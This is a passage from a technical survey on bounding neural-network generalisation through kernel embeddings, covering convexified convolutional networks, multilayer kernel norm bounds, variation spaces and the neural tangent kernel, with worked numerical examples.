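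To make the error term concrete, Sinha and colleagues cover the set of parameters, much as a weight grid does, rather than an RKHS ball. They assume that the loss is Lipschitz in the model's parameters. With P parameters and n examples, the error is of order √(P/n). For a million weights and 50,000 examples, this is about 4.5 before constants, so the guarantee is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. A second theorem, on how far the adversary moves the examples on average, also uses covers of the parameter set.

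They train a network with three convolutional layers on MNIST and plot its certified loss against its worst-case loss on test data. The certified loss is higher than the worst-case test loss and nearly equals it at the level of robustness reached in training. But the plot leaves out the error term that contains the covering number. They acknowledge that bounds of this kind may be too large to be practical in security-critical applications.

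Cranko and colleagues use the RKHS embedding of networks, but without covering numbers. They prove that, for convex losses, the worst-case expected loss over all distributions within transport cost r of the original distribution equals the average loss plus r times the loss's Lipschitz constant. For other losses, this sum is an upper bound. Computing the Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, so they train kernel functions instead and connect these to networks by citing the embedding of networks in the RKHS of the kernel 1/(2 − x·x′).

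Every function in a ball of radius B in this RKHS is B-Lipschitz. Like the entropy bounds, this limit on the slope can be loose. An erf network with Λ = 3 has a slope of at most 9, while its ball allows slopes of up to 10^27. Cranko and colleagues also found the limit loose in practice and replaced it with an estimate from sampled points. For Gaussian kernels, the number of points needed for accuracy ε is of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and nearly independent of the input dimension. For the kernel 1/(2 − x·x′), they leave open whether a polynomial number is enough.

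They tested both kernels in 2020 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and features extracted from CIFAR-10, against attacks that change each test image slightly. The Gaussian kernel classified more of the attacked images correctly than two kinds of network trained to have a small Lipschitz constant. The kernel 1/(2 − x·x′), stacked five layers deep, performed about as well as the ReLU version of those networks.

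## Convolutional and layer-by-layer embeddings

The recursive kernel treats an image as an unstructured list of pixels, while a convolutional network applies the same filters to every patch. An embedding can use this structure by placing the filters in an RKHS before assembling the network.

### Filters in an RKHS

Zhang, Liang and Wainwright (2016), in *Convexified Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked this out for networks with one convolutional layer. Such a network cuts the input x into P patches z_1(x), …, z_P(x), each of length at most 1, and applies r filters to all of them. Its output is

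f(x) = Σ_j Σ_p α_jp σ(w_j·z_p(x)),

where α_jp is the output weight of filter j at patch p. Suppose that each filter w_j has length at most Λ, and that the P output weights of each filter form a vector α_j of length at most Λ.

With the linear activation σ(t) = t, the output depends on the weights only through the matrix

A = w_1α_1ᵀ + … + w_rα_rᵀ,

whose p-th column multiplies the p-th patch. This matrix has rank at most r because all the patches share the same r filters. If every patch had its own filters, the columns could be unrelated and the rank could be higher. Weight sharing therefore amounts to a limit on the rank.

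A limit on the rank complicates optimisation because the allowed set is not convex. For example, the average of two rank-1 matrices usually has rank 2. Zhang and colleagues instead limit the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Each term w_jα_jᵀ has one nonzero singular value of at most Λ², so the nuclear norm of A is at most rΛ². The matrices within this limit form a convex set that represents every network in the class, along with many other functions.

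For smooth activations, the method replaces each patch z with its features φ(z) under the kernel 1/(2 − z·z′). The power-series argument used for fully connected networks shows that the filter σ(w_j·z) is a linear function of φ(z) with norm at most some C(Λ), so the nuclear-norm limit becomes rΛC(Λ). The matrix now has infinitely many rows, but if the loss is convex, the representer theorem again reduces training to a finite-dimensional convex problem.

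### What sharing adds to the guarantee

For a ρ-Lipschitz loss, Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the trained function exceeds that of the best network in the class by at most

c · ρ · rΛC(Λ) · √( ln(nP) · E‖K(X)‖ / n ),

where c is a constant and ‖K(X)‖ is the spectral norm of the P × P table of kernel values between the patches of one random image. For networks with separate filters at every patch, the recursive kernel gives a similar bound with P in place of ln(nP) · E‖K(X)‖. Since ‖K(X)‖ can be far smaller than P, they conclude that sharing can reduce the number of examples by a factor of up to P, apart from logarithms. They acknowledge that a comparison of two upper bounds does not prove this rigorously.

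For the kernel 1/(2 − z·z′), however, the saving is at most a factor of 2. The constant feature contributes ½ to every entry of K(X), which alone gives the matrix a spectral norm of P/2, and the other features can only increase it. The factor ln(nP) more than cancels this saving. With 10,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels and 5 × 5 patches, P is 576 and ln(nP) is about 16, so the bound for shared filters is larger than the bound for separate ones, ignoring constants.

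### Results on images

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary convolutional networks using ReLU on MNIST, four harder versions of MNIST, and CIFAR-10. The digit experiments used 10,000 training images. The table gives the percentage of test images that each method misclassified.

| Data | One layer, ordinary | One layer, convexified | Two layers, ordinary | Two layers, convexified |
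|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic digits | 3.37 | 2.38 | 2.11 | 1.38 |
| Random background | 9.83 | 7.45 | 5.64 | 4.32 |
| Rotated | 18.84 | 13.39 | 8.27 | 6.98 |
| Image background | 14.23 | 10.40 | 10.17 | 7.46 |
| Image background, rotated | 45.96 | 42.28 | 32.43 | 30.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.14 | 23.62 | 24.98 | 20.52 |

The convexified networks made fewer errors in every comparison. On digits with image backgrounds, the two-layer version had an error of 7.5%, compared with 22% for the recursive kernel. The two methods used different contrast normalisation, so the kernel may not account for all of the improvement. Zhang and colleagues note that the CIFAR-10 figures were not state of the art even at the time.

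These results are only loosely connected to the theorem, which covers a single convolutional layer. Deeper networks were trained one layer at a time, with each layer frozen before the next was trained, and this procedure has no guarantee. The experiments also used a Gaussian kernel. On unit-norm patches, its RKHS contains filters with polynomial or sine activations, but not those with erf or smoothed ReLU activations.

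The nuclear-norm limit mattered little in practice. On rotated digits with image backgrounds, replacing it with a Frobenius-norm limit raised the error from 30.2% to 30.7%, while replacing the Gaussian kernel with a linear one raised it to 38.5%.

### A kernel with many convolutional layers

Bietti and Mairal (2017), in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, constructed a kernel that has several convolutional layers itself. It turns an image into a sequence of maps. Each map assigns a vector to every location, and after the first layer these vectors can have infinitely many entries. Every layer performs three operations:

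1. Patch extraction collects the vectors in a small neighbourhood of each location into one patch, scaled so that the total length of the map stays the same.
2. Kernel mapping replaces each patch z with its feature vector φ(z).
3. Pooling averages the feature vectors of nearby locations with Gaussian weights, which never increases the length of the map.

The kernel for the second operation is

K(z, z′) = ‖z‖ ‖z′‖ κ(u), where u = z·z′/(‖z‖ ‖z′‖)

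is the cosine of the angle between the patches. The function κ(u) = b_0 + b_1u + b_2u² + … has nonnegative coefficients and satisfies κ(1) = 1 and κ′(1) = 1. Both 1/(2 − u) and e^(u−1) qualify.

The condition κ(1) = 1 gives φ(z) the same length as z. The condition on the slope ensures that the mapping never moves two patches further apart. As the coefficients are nonnegative, the slope of κ is at most 1 everywhere between −1 and 1, so κ(u) ≥ u and

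‖φ(z) − φ(z′)‖² = ‖z‖² + ‖z′‖² − 2‖z‖ ‖z′‖ κ(u) ≤ ‖z − z′‖².

The construction's kernel K(x, y) is the inner product of the final maps of images x and y. For images of length at most 1, K(x, x) is at most 1 at any depth, so a ball of radius B in the kernel's RKHS has Rademacher complexity at most B/√n. Every function in the ball is also B-Lipschitz.

Pooling also adds stability to shifts and deformations. Bietti and Mairal prove that shifting an image changes its final map by an amount inversely proportional to the scale of the last pooling layer. Stretching or bending the image changes the map in proportion to the size of the deformation, with a factor that grows linearly with the number of layers. A function therefore needs a large RKHS norm to give very different outputs for an image and a slightly deformed copy.

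### A rescaled activation

Because φ(z) has the same length as z, the usual neuron σ(w·z) does not fit this kernel directly. The RKHS contains a rescaled version,

‖z‖ · σ( w·z / ‖z‖ ).

If σ(t) = β_0 + β_1t + β_2t² + …, its squared norm is at most G(‖w‖²), where

G(t) = β_0²/b_0 + (β_1²/b_1) t + (β_2²/b_2) t² + ….

For κ(u) = 1/(2 − u), this is the same sum as in the fully connected case.

Rescaling has no effect on ReLU, since ‖z‖ ReLU(w·z/‖z‖) = ReLU(w·z). But ReLU still has no power series, so Bietti and Mairal use a smoothed version. For other activations, rescaling changes the network. In the upper layers, ‖z‖ is the length of the kernel's patch, which may have infinitely many entries, rather than the length of the network's own patch. The networks in the theorem are therefore similar but not identical to practical ones.

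### The nested norm bound

Consider a network with D − 1 convolutional layers of this kind and a linear output layer with weights w. Proposition 14 of Bietti and Mairal bounds its RKHS norm by

‖f‖² ≤ ‖w‖² · G( ‖W_(D−1)‖² · G( … ‖W_2‖² · G( ‖W_1‖_F² ) … ) ).

The formula uses the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the later ones, with the squares averaged over the positions in a patch. It has the same nested form as Lemma 1 of Zhang, Lee and Jordan, but it uses the norms of one particular network instead of a common limit Λ on the absolute weights.

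With κ(u) = u and a linear activation, G(t) = t and the nesting collapses into a plain product:

‖f‖ ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖W_(D−1)‖ ⋯ ‖W_2‖ · ‖W_1‖_F.

For the earlier example of nine 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrices and a final row of norm 1, the product is √1000 ≈ 31.6, which gives a Rademacher bound of 0.14 at n = 50,000. The true norm is 1, because the network computes w·x with ‖w‖ = 1. The extra factor of √1000 comes from the Frobenius norm of the first layer. Unlike the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, this bound has no correction for width. The lower bound of Vardi, Shamir and Srebro rules out such a bound for ReLU, so G must grow without limit as a smoothed ReLU approaches ReLU.

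Bietti and Mairal also consider the case where every layer norm is at most 1. If the activation is κ, then β_j = b_j and G = κ, which is at most 1 on [0, 1]. The formula then gives ‖f‖ ≤ 1 at any depth.

That conclusion needs the condition σ(0) = 0, which the proposition omits. A counterexample uses κ(u) = 1/(2 − u), an image with a single location, and 100 filters whose weights are all zero. Each filter outputs σ(0) = ½ on an input of length 1. If every output weight is 0.1, the vector of output weights has length 1 and the network outputs 5, but a function of norm 1 can output at most 1 on this input. Proposition 13 in the same paper multiplies by the number of filters and gives a valid bound of 7.1.

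With the constant removed, so that σ(u) = κ(u) − ½, a short calculation confirms the nested formula. When the layer norms are 1, the formula gives 0.71 for one convolutional layer, 0.41 for two and 0.21 for three.

For some activations, the bound can be large even when the layer norms are small. For σ(t) = t² and the same kernel, G(t) = 8t². When all layer norms equal 1, the bound B on ‖f‖ is 2.8 with one convolutional layer, 23 with two and about 1,450 with three. Reducing B/√n to 0.1 then requires 800, 51,000 and 210 million examples, respectively.

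### Why a trained network does not reveal its norm

The RKHS norm is easy to compute for an explicit sum of kernel functions, like the one in the representer theorem, but a trained convolutional network does not come in this form. Its filters determine one weight vector in the feature space, and the nested formula bounds the length of that vector. The RKHS norm is the length of the shortest vector that gives the same function, which may be much shorter than the one the filters determine.

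In *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019) add that evaluating the multilayer kernel is intractable in their setting, so the standard kernel formulas do not help. A ReLU network also has no norm in this RKHS, so they treat it as if it were a smoothed version of itself and hope the resulting methods work for the original network.

They estimate the norm from below and above. The norm ‖f‖ is the largest inner product ⟨f, v⟩ over all v of length at most 1, so maximizing over a smaller set of v gives a lower estimate. If v is the difference between the features of x + δ and those of x, with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1, the inner product is f(x + δ) − f(x). The largest change in output under a perturbation of length at most 1 is therefore a lower estimate. The largest gradient of f is another, and small deformations of x give a third. The upper estimate is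 a function of the layers' spectral norms, as in Proposition 14.

### Norm estimates as training penalties

Bietti and colleagues added the lower estimates to the training loss as penalties, taking the maximum over each small batch of examples. They controlled the upper estimate by limiting each layer's spectral norm and tightening the limit during the first epochs. The table gives test accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 after training on 1,000 images. Augmentation means random flips and crops.

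| Network | Weight decay | Spectral limit | Gradient penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, augmented | 51.32 | 54.14 | 54.80 | 55.24 |
| VGG-11, not augmented | 43.95 | 46.70 | 46.37 | 46.80 |
| ResNet-18, augmented | 44.85 | 47.12 | 48.99 | 49.06 |
| ResNet-18, not augmented | 37.09 | 37.28 | 44.97 | 44.92 |

The combined method beat weight decay by about 3 to 8 percentage points. Adding the spectral limit to the gradient penalty gained less than half a point, and in one row it made no real difference. The main results also relied on 10,000 labelled images for tuning, ten times as many as the networks trained on.

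When Bietti and colleagues trained networks on 300 MNIST digits, accuracy rose from 89.3% with weight decay to 94.2% with a penalty on perturbations, and to 95.2% with an added penalty on deformations. Adding deformed digits to the training set instead gave 92.4%. In detecting related proteins from 100 sequences per task, the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.43 with weight decay to 0.63 with a perturbation penalty and a spectral limit.

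### What a lower estimate cannot certify

The experiments show that the penalties can help on small data sets, but a generalisation bound needs an upper limit on the norm. For inputs of length at most 1, Bietti and colleagues prove that a network's error rate under perturbations of length ε is at most

(fraction of training examples with margin below γ + 2ε‖f‖) + Õ( ‖f‖ / (γ√n) ).

Both terms increase with ‖f‖. A lower estimate of ‖f‖ doesn't limit how large the norm can be, so substituting it into the formula doesn't guarantee anything. In practice the estimate is even lower, because the search covers only a few images at a time and gradient ascent may miss the worst perturbation.

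In their experiments, adversarial training, which fits the labels on the worst perturbation of each training image, lowered the perturbation estimate but raised the product of the spectral norms as the allowed perturbations grew. They suggest that such networks may be stable only near the training images and have a large RKHS norm overall. Separate penalties on perturbations or gradients kept the two quantities closer together.

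The upper estimate has the opposite weakness. Limiting the spectral norms alone did not make networks robust to attacks on CIFAR-10, although it helped in combination with adversarial training. Bietti and colleagues plotted the margins that the theorem requires, divided by the lower estimate as an approximation to ‖f‖. The plot matched the trend in test accuracy under attack, but it does not guarantee robustness.

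### Networks whose connections are kernel functions

One way around the problem is to build the network from RKHS functions. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks have a learned function of one variable on every connection, and each neuron only sums its inputs. Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Generalization Bounds and Model Complexity for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, cover such a network by the layer-by-layer argument that Bartlett and colleagues used for weight matrices, with the layers' Lipschitz constants in place of spectral norms. When the learned functions are combinations of fixed basis functions, such as splines, the entropy again grows like 1/ε². It depends on the square of the product of the Lipschitz constants, but only logarithmically on the width and the number of basis functions. For functions from an RKHS with a low-rank structure, their bound is polynomial in the ranks and the Lipschitz constants.

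Chen, Zhong and Ma (2026), in *Wahkon*, take the function on every connection from a single RKHS and penalise the sum of the squared norms. Each learned function is a combination of n kernel functions, by the same reasoning as the representer theorem. Training works with these combinations directly, so the norms are easy to compute. However, these are norms of the individual connections. The composed network need not lie in the same RKHS, so it may not have a norm there.

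Its complexity again has to come from composing covers. Chen and colleagues assume that a ball in the RKHS has entropy of order ε^(−1/α), where a larger α means smoother functions, and that the norms of the connections into a layer of width m are at most of order m^(−β). Their bound for the whole network is

ln N(F, ε) ≤ C · (product of all layer widths)^(1 + 1/α − β/α) · ε^(−1/α).

The constant C contains the depth and the Lipschitz constants, so the bound does not explicitly show the factor that dominates most other bounds for deep networks. If nine layers above the first each have slope 2, they magnify an error in the first layer 512 times. For α = 2, covering the first layer accurately enough to compensate multiplies its entropy by √512 ≈ 23.

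The product of widths also overstates the entropy of deep networks when the norms shrink slowly. Chen and colleagues predicted protein levels in bone marrow cells using a network with widths 30, 15, 15, 15 and 1. For β = 1, the exponent is 1 and the product is 101,250. With α = 2, the layer entropies from their proof add up to only about 1,140 in the same units, before accounting for the Lipschitz constants. In their experiments, they based the penalty on the number of connections, 915 in this network, because they consider the product too pessimistic in practice.

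Their rate for the squared error is of order (A/n)^(2α/(2α+1)), plus the error of the best network in the class, where A is the width factor and n is the sample size. With A = 101,250 and about 3,070 training cells, A/n is about 33, so the rate gives little information about the error at this sample size. The network nevertheless had a lower average error over 25 proteins than an ordinary network, a standard Kolmogorov–Arnold network and a kernel method derived from infinitely wide networks.

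### One space for a whole stack

Bouhsine (2026), in *Action at a Distance*, returns to the idea of one RKHS for the entire network, using neurons that are kernel functions themselves. A neuron with centre w computes

k(w, x) = (w·x + b)² / (‖x − w‖² + ε),

where ε is now a positive constant in the kernel. The numerator responds to the direction of x and the denominator to its distance from w. If all neurons in a layer share b and ε, each output is an explicit sum of kernel functions, and its exact norm follows from the trained weights. For inputs of length at most R, a ball of radius B has Rademacher complexity at most

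B(R² + b) / √(nε).

With R = b = ε = 1, this is 2B/√n.

If we stack layers and freeze the lower ones, the next layer still has an exact norm, but in the RKHS of a kernel that depends on the frozen weights. If those weights were learned from the same training data, the standard bound for a fixed kernel does not apply without further work.

Bouhsine uses Sobolev spaces when the space must be fixed in advance. One such space contains every stack of a given depth whose centres, biases and coefficients stay within set limits, provided that ε is bounded away from zero. However, the bounds on the norm grow rapidly, and Bouhsine describes this global picture as coarse.

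The chain rule suggests why. The s-th derivative of a composition contains the s-th power of the inner function's slope. A Sobolev space on ten-dimensional inputs is an RKHS only if its order s is at least 6, so if the lower layers together have slope 512, that term alone can contribute a factor of 512^6, or about 10^16.

The neurons work in large models. Bouhsine used them in place of the usual activation in a 261-million-parameter language model, and perplexity on the WikiText benchmark, where lower is better, fell from 44.2 to 39.0 in the better of the two variants with learned output scaling. Training was about 8% slower. Bouhsine gives no useful capacity bound for these models and names the gap between the exact norm of one layer and the coarse bound for the full stack of layers as the next theoretical problem.

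## What the Hilbert space leaves out

The embeddings so far need a smooth activation. Every function in the RKHS of the kernel 1/(2 − x·x′) is a power series in the coordinates of x that converges for inputs of length below √2, so it has derivatives of every order throughout the unit ball. ReLU has a kink at zero, so if the inputs fill that ball, ReLU(w·x) has no finite RKHS norm unless w = 0.

On a finite training set, some function in the RKHS matches the neuron at every input. But its norm depends on the inputs and grows without limit as they fill the ball. The two usual remedies are to smooth the activation or to choose a rougher kernel.

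### Smoothing the activation

A function with a small norm in the Hilbert space can roughly approximate ReLU. For t between −1 and 1, the polynomial 1/16 + t/2 + t²/2 stays within 0.0625 of ReLU(t). With t = w·x and ‖w‖ = 1, the formula for the norm of a neuron gives this polynomial a norm of √(2/256 + 1 + 2) ≈ 1.73.

An accurate copy is extremely expensive. Suppose that a function f of norm B lies within ε of the neuron. Along the line through w, f depends on one variable, and dropping its terms of degree above J changes it by at most B · 2^(−(J+1)/2). What remains is a polynomial of degree J. By a classical theorem of Bernstein, such a polynomial cannot approximate ReLU on [−1, 1] with an error much below 0.14/J. Hence, for every large J,

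B ≥ 2^((J+1)/2) · (0.14/J − ε).

Choosing the best J shows that B must exceed 10^6 for ε = 0.002 and 10^16 for ε = 0.001. This accuracy can matter because, if the absolute output weights of a network sum to 100, an error of 0.001 in each neuron can add up to an error of 0.1 in the output.

### Choosing a rougher kernel

A Sobolev space of lower order s contains rougher functions, and s need not be a whole number. A ReLU neuron belongs to such a space only if s is below 3/2, because its first derivative jumps. But a Sobolev space is an RKHS only if s exceeds d/2, where d is the number of inputs. Both conditions can hold with one or two inputs, but not with three or more.

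A more natural candidate is a kernel made from ReLU neurons themselves, which Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, analyses in detail. Draw a direction v uniformly from the unit sphere and set

K(x, x′) = E_v [ ReLU(v·x) · ReLU(v·x′) ].

Bach also includes biases by appending a constant coordinate to every input. The features of this kernel are all the ReLU neurons, but its RKHS contains no individual neuron.

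To see why, replace the sphere by M random directions v_1, …, v_M. The functions are then averages

f(x) = (1/M) · [ η_1 ReLU(v_1·x) + … + η_M ReLU(v_M·x) ],

and the RKHS norm is the root mean square of the coefficients η_r. To obtain the single neuron ReLU(v_1·x), we have to set η_1 = M and all other coefficients to zero. No combination of the other neurons can replace it, since none of them has its kink in the same place. The norm is therefore √(M²/M) = √M, which is 1,000 for a million directions and infinite in the limit.

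The only exception is a single input without a bias. The sphere then consists of the two directions 1 and −1, and the neuron has norm √2. Adding a second input or a bias makes the norm infinite.

### Adding absolute values instead of squares

If we instead measure the coefficients by their mean absolute value, the single neuron has norm M/M = 1, however many directions there are. A function that uses all M neurons with η_r = 1 has norm 1 by either measure, so only squaring the coefficients penalises concentration on a few neurons.

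The variation space, which in closely related versions is called the Barron space, uses the second measure. It contains every function of the form

f(x) = ∫ ReLU(v·x) dμ(v),

where μ assigns positive and negative weight to the unit directions v. The variation norm is the smallest total absolute weight that produces f. For a network with output weights u_j and incoming weight vectors w_j, it is at most |u_1|‖w_1‖ + … + |u_m|‖w_m‖. Bartolucci and colleagues point out that μ must be allowed to put weight on single points, because a smooth density over directions would exclude every network of finite width.

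The rescaling argument that linked weight decay to a product of layer norms also applies to each neuron separately. Minimising the sum of squared weights over both layers therefore minimises twice the sum above. If we fix the hidden weights at random values and train only the output weights, the same penalty gives the RKHS norm of the sampled kernel.

The variation norm never exceeds the norm in Bach's RKHS, so the variation space contains that RKHS. The two norms can differ greatly even for functions in both spaces. A linear function w·x with ‖w‖ = 1 is ReLU(w·x) − ReLU(−w·x), so its variation norm is at most 2. Its RKHS norm is 2√d, which is 56 for a 784-pixel image.

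The two spaces differ even more on functions that depend on x only through one direction, f(x) = g(w·x). The variation norm of such a function depends on g, not on the number of inputs d. Bach's general condition for membership in the RKHS requires about d/2 bounded derivatives. With 784 inputs and a bias, 394 derivatives are enough, and Bach shows that 393 are not always enough, even for a function of a single direction.

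### The size of the variation ball

The larger space still has a small Rademacher complexity. A ball of radius B consists of weighted sums of neurons whose absolute weights add up to at most B. As with the erf networks, the function that best matches a pattern of signs puts all its weight on one neuron, and the contraction lemma removes the activation from the bound. Because ReLU is not odd, the absolute value introduces a factor of 2, as in peeling. For inputs of length at most 1, this gives R̂ ≤ 2B/√n, compared with B/√n for an RKHS ball whose kernel is at most 1. For B = 10 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.089. With a ρ-Lipschitz loss, it leads to Bach's bound of 4ρB/√n on the expected uniform deviation.

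| | Bach's RKHS | Variation space |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of one neuron, ‖w‖ = 1, d ≥ 2 | Infinite | At most 1 |
| Norm of a linear function, ‖w‖ = 1 | 2√d | At most 2 |
| Rademacher complexity of a ball of radius B | At most B/√(2dn) | At most 2B/√n |
| A best fit to n examples | n known kernel functions | At most n neurons, unknown in advance |

The RKHS bound has the extra factor 1/√(2d) because K(x, x) is only 1/(2d) for inputs of length 1. A ball large enough to contain the linear functions with ‖w‖ = 1 has B = 2√d, so the √d cancels.

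The metric entropies of the variation ball and the RKHS ball also grow at similar rates as the covering radius ε shrinks, although only the variation ball contains the neurons. For neurons with biases, Bach shows that about ε^(−2d/(d+3)) neurons can approximate any function in the unit variation ball to within ε, ignoring constants that depend on d. Putting their weights on a grid gives a cover whose entropy has the same exponent, up to a logarithmic factor. Siegel and Xu proved a lower bound with this exponent. Bach's RKHS behaves like a Sobolev space of order s = (d+3)/2, and the Sobolev entropy (B/ε)^(d/s) also has exponent 2d/(d+3). This exponent is 1.54 for ten inputs and approaches 2 as d grows.

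Training over a variation ball is computationally harder than training over an RKHS ball, which only requires finding n coefficients for known functions. Bach's algorithm for the variation ball adds one neuron at a time, and finding the best neuron to add is NP-hard for ReLU. Drawing neurons at random and penalising their absolute weights does not help in general, because it can take exponentially many draws to come close to the right ones. Bach leaves open whether a polynomial-time method with comparable guarantees exists.

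When the target depends on s unknown directions, Bach's bound on the excess risk falls like n^(−1/(s+3)), up to a logarithm, but his bound for the RKHS falls only like n^(−1/(d+3)). With s = 1 and d = 784, halving the first bound takes about 16 times as many examples, and halving the second takes 2^787 times as many. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison doesn't prove that the kernel method does worse.

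### Reproducing kernel Banach spaces

The variation space is a reproducing kernel Banach space (RKBS), a complete normed space of functions where each input x has a constant C_x with |f(x)| ≤ C_x‖f‖ for every f. So functions that are close in norm are close at every input, as in an RKHS. Unlike an RKHS, the variation space has no inner product, so it is not a Hilbert space.

*Deep Networks are Reproducing Kernel Chains* (Heeringa, Spek and Brune, 2025) pairs a space of functions of the input with a space of functions of the weights. The kernel is less symmetric than that of a Hilbert space because it takes one input and one weight vector rather than two inputs, so the neuron σ(w·x) can itself be a kernel.

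This definition alone does not limit complexity. The continuous functions on the unit ball, with the largest absolute value as their norm, also form an RKBS. The unit ball of this space contains a function that matches any pattern of signs on distinct inputs, so its Rademacher complexity is 1. The bound 2B/√n comes from the sum of absolute weights, not from the reproducing property.

The definition does not guarantee a representer theorem either. *Featured Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces for Learning and Neural Networks* (De la Higuera, Herrera and Velasco, 2026) identifies further conditions under which one holds, but does not cover generalisation bounds. For one hidden layer, Bartolucci and colleagues prove that a finite network solves the regularised training problem. This limits how many neurons are needed but, unlike the theorem for an RKHS, does not make the problem easy to solve.

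Heeringa and colleagues extend the construction to deep networks by composing kernels. Composing the functions of shallow networks instead would insert an extra linear layer wherever one network's output becomes another's input. Every deep network belongs to the resulting chain space of the same depth. Conversely, on n data points, every function in the chain space equals a deep network with at most n neurons in each hidden layer. For depth 10 and 50,000 examples, their upper bound on the number of parameters is about 27 billion. The theorem describes which functions the space contains, not how well they can fit random signs.

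### Variation spaces for deep networks

Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, construct spaces for which both questions have an answer. They start from a set of linear functions with bounded weights and biases. For ReLU, the unit ball at each further depth contains all sums

u_1 ReLU(f_1) + u_2 ReLU(f_2) + …, with |u_1| + |u_2| + … ≤ 1,

where every f_j belongs to the unit ball one layer below, together with the limits of such sums. The norm of a function is the factor by which this ball must grow to contain it.

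The Rademacher complexity of the unit ball at depth D is at most a constant times √((D + ln d)/n). The proof follows the exponential peeling argument of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir. Without biases, and with first-layer weight vectors of length at most 1, it gives the same bound as for Frobenius norms with Λ = 1, which was 0.02 for D = 10 and n = 50,000. The entropy in root-mean-square distance is at most of order (D + ln d)/ε², and at least of order ε^(−2d/(d+3)), as for the shallow ball.

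The product of the layer norms is now in the radius, because a network's norm can be as large as its path norm. To compute the path norm, we take each path from a first-layer neuron to the output, multiply together the absolute weights along it and the size of that neuron's incoming weights, and add up the results.

For the earlier example of nine 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrices followed by a row of length 1, the path norm is at most √1000 ≈ 31.6. This gives a Rademacher bound of 0.67, compared with 670 billion from the Frobenius norms. If every entry of the matrices and the final row is instead ±1/√1000, the path norm is 3 × 10^13 and the bound is again 670 billion. The deep variation norm therefore suits layers in which each neuron has few strong inputs.

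For networks with a single input, Nakhleh and Nowak prove that the deep unit ball fits inside a fixed multiple of the shallow one, and that the multiple does not depend on the depth. The shallow norm of a function on these inputs is at least its total change in slope. A network of depth 10 with two neurons per hidden layer can produce a sawtooth on [0, 1] with 256 teeth of height 1. The sawtooth's slope switches 511 times between 512 and −512, so its shallow norm is at least 511 × 1,024 ≈ 523,000. Depth can lower this norm by at most that fixed factor. Such sawtooths are a standard demonstration of the power of depth, but that power comes from multiplying large weights across layers.

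With several inputs, the same theorem rules out rapid oscillation along any single direction, but depth does add some functions. A pyramid whose height falls in proportion to the ℓ1 distance from its centre has a finite norm at depth 3. With more than one input, its norm at depth 2 is infinite, so the shallow variation space excludes it. Nakhleh and Nowak note that few other functions are known to have a finite norm at depth 3 but an infinite one at depth 2.

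### The neural tangent kernel

A different way to use an RKHS is to embed only the functions that training can reach from its starting weights. Consider the two-layer network

f(x) = (1/√m) · [ a_1 ReLU(w_1·x) + … + a_m ReLU(w_m·x) ],

where every a_r is fixed at 1 or −1 and the vectors w_r start as random normal vectors. ReLU(w_r·x) equals w_r·x if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. As long as no neuron switches on or off for the input x, the output is exactly linear in the weights:

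f(x) = w_1·φ_1(x) + … + w_m·φ_m(x), where φ_r(x) = a_r x/√m if neuron r is on at the start, and 0 otherwise.

The vectors φ_r(x) are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. For smooth activations and deeper networks, the same features come from a first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights. Their inner product is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Here it equals x·x′ times the share of neurons that are on for both inputs. For a very wide network that share is (π − θ)/(2π), where θ is the angle between the inputs, so

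K(x, x′) = x·x′ · (π − θ)/(2π).

If training moves the weights by a total distance R, the change in the network's function lies in a ball of radius R in the Hilbert space. Inputs of length 1 have K(x, x) = ½, so the Rademacher complexity of this ball is at most R/√(2n). The starting function is fixed, so it adds nothing to the complexity.

To estimate how wide the network must be, suppose that all neurons move equally far, by R/√m. For an input of length 1, only neurons with |w_r·x| ≤ R/√m at the start can switch, and these make up about 0.8R/√m of the network. Each neuron that switches adds an error of at most R/m to the output, so the total error is at most about 0.8R²/√m. Keeping this below 0.01 takes 6,400 neurons for R = 1, but 64 million for R = 10.

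The distance R depends on the labels. Let H be the n × n table of kernel values between training inputs, and y the vector of labels. By the representer theorem, the smallest function that fits all the labels has norm √(yᵀH⁻¹y). With a 1-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1, twice the Rademacher complexity is then

√( 2yᵀH⁻¹y / n ).

Arora and co-authors proved a bound of this order in 2019 for gradient descent on sufficiently wide two-layer networks. Unlike a bound for the whole class, it distinguishes real labels from random ones. When the labels are random signs, yᵀH⁻¹y averages at least 2n, and at 2n the bound is 2, which is vacuous. For a linear target on 784 inputs with labels of typical size 1, yᵀH⁻¹y is at most about 3,100, so with n = 50,000 the bound is at most 0.35.

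The theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue λ_0 of H to be positive, and the width to grow as a power of n and 1/λ_0. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls this a strong assumption, because λ_0 approaches zero as the training set grows. The paper cites a width of order n⁶/λ_0⁴ from early analyses of this kind, which is more than 10^29 neurons for 50,000 examples and the kernel above.

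Li and colleagues assume instead that the labels are separable with margin γ, meaning that some function of norm 1 in the NTK's RKHS has the correct sign and an absolute value of at least γ on the data. For networks with L hidden layers trained by gradient descent, they prove an excess risk of order

L⁶/(nγ²),

up to logarithms. Earlier results for deep networks either fell only like 1/√n or required smooth activations and grew exponentially with depth. The new rate contains no product of layer norms. The random starting weights roughly preserve the length of a signal from layer to layer, and the trained weights stay close enough for the network's Lipschitz constant to grow only like L².

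Their theorem needs a width of order L^16/γ⁸. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network with ten hidden layers and γ = 0.1 needs 10^24 neurons per layer, and the rate falls below 1 only with more than 100 million examples. Apart from the factor L⁶, the rate is the best one known for a support vector machine with the same kernel. The guarantee therefore matches the performance of a kernel method but cannot show that a network does better.

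### Targets that defeat every fixed kernel

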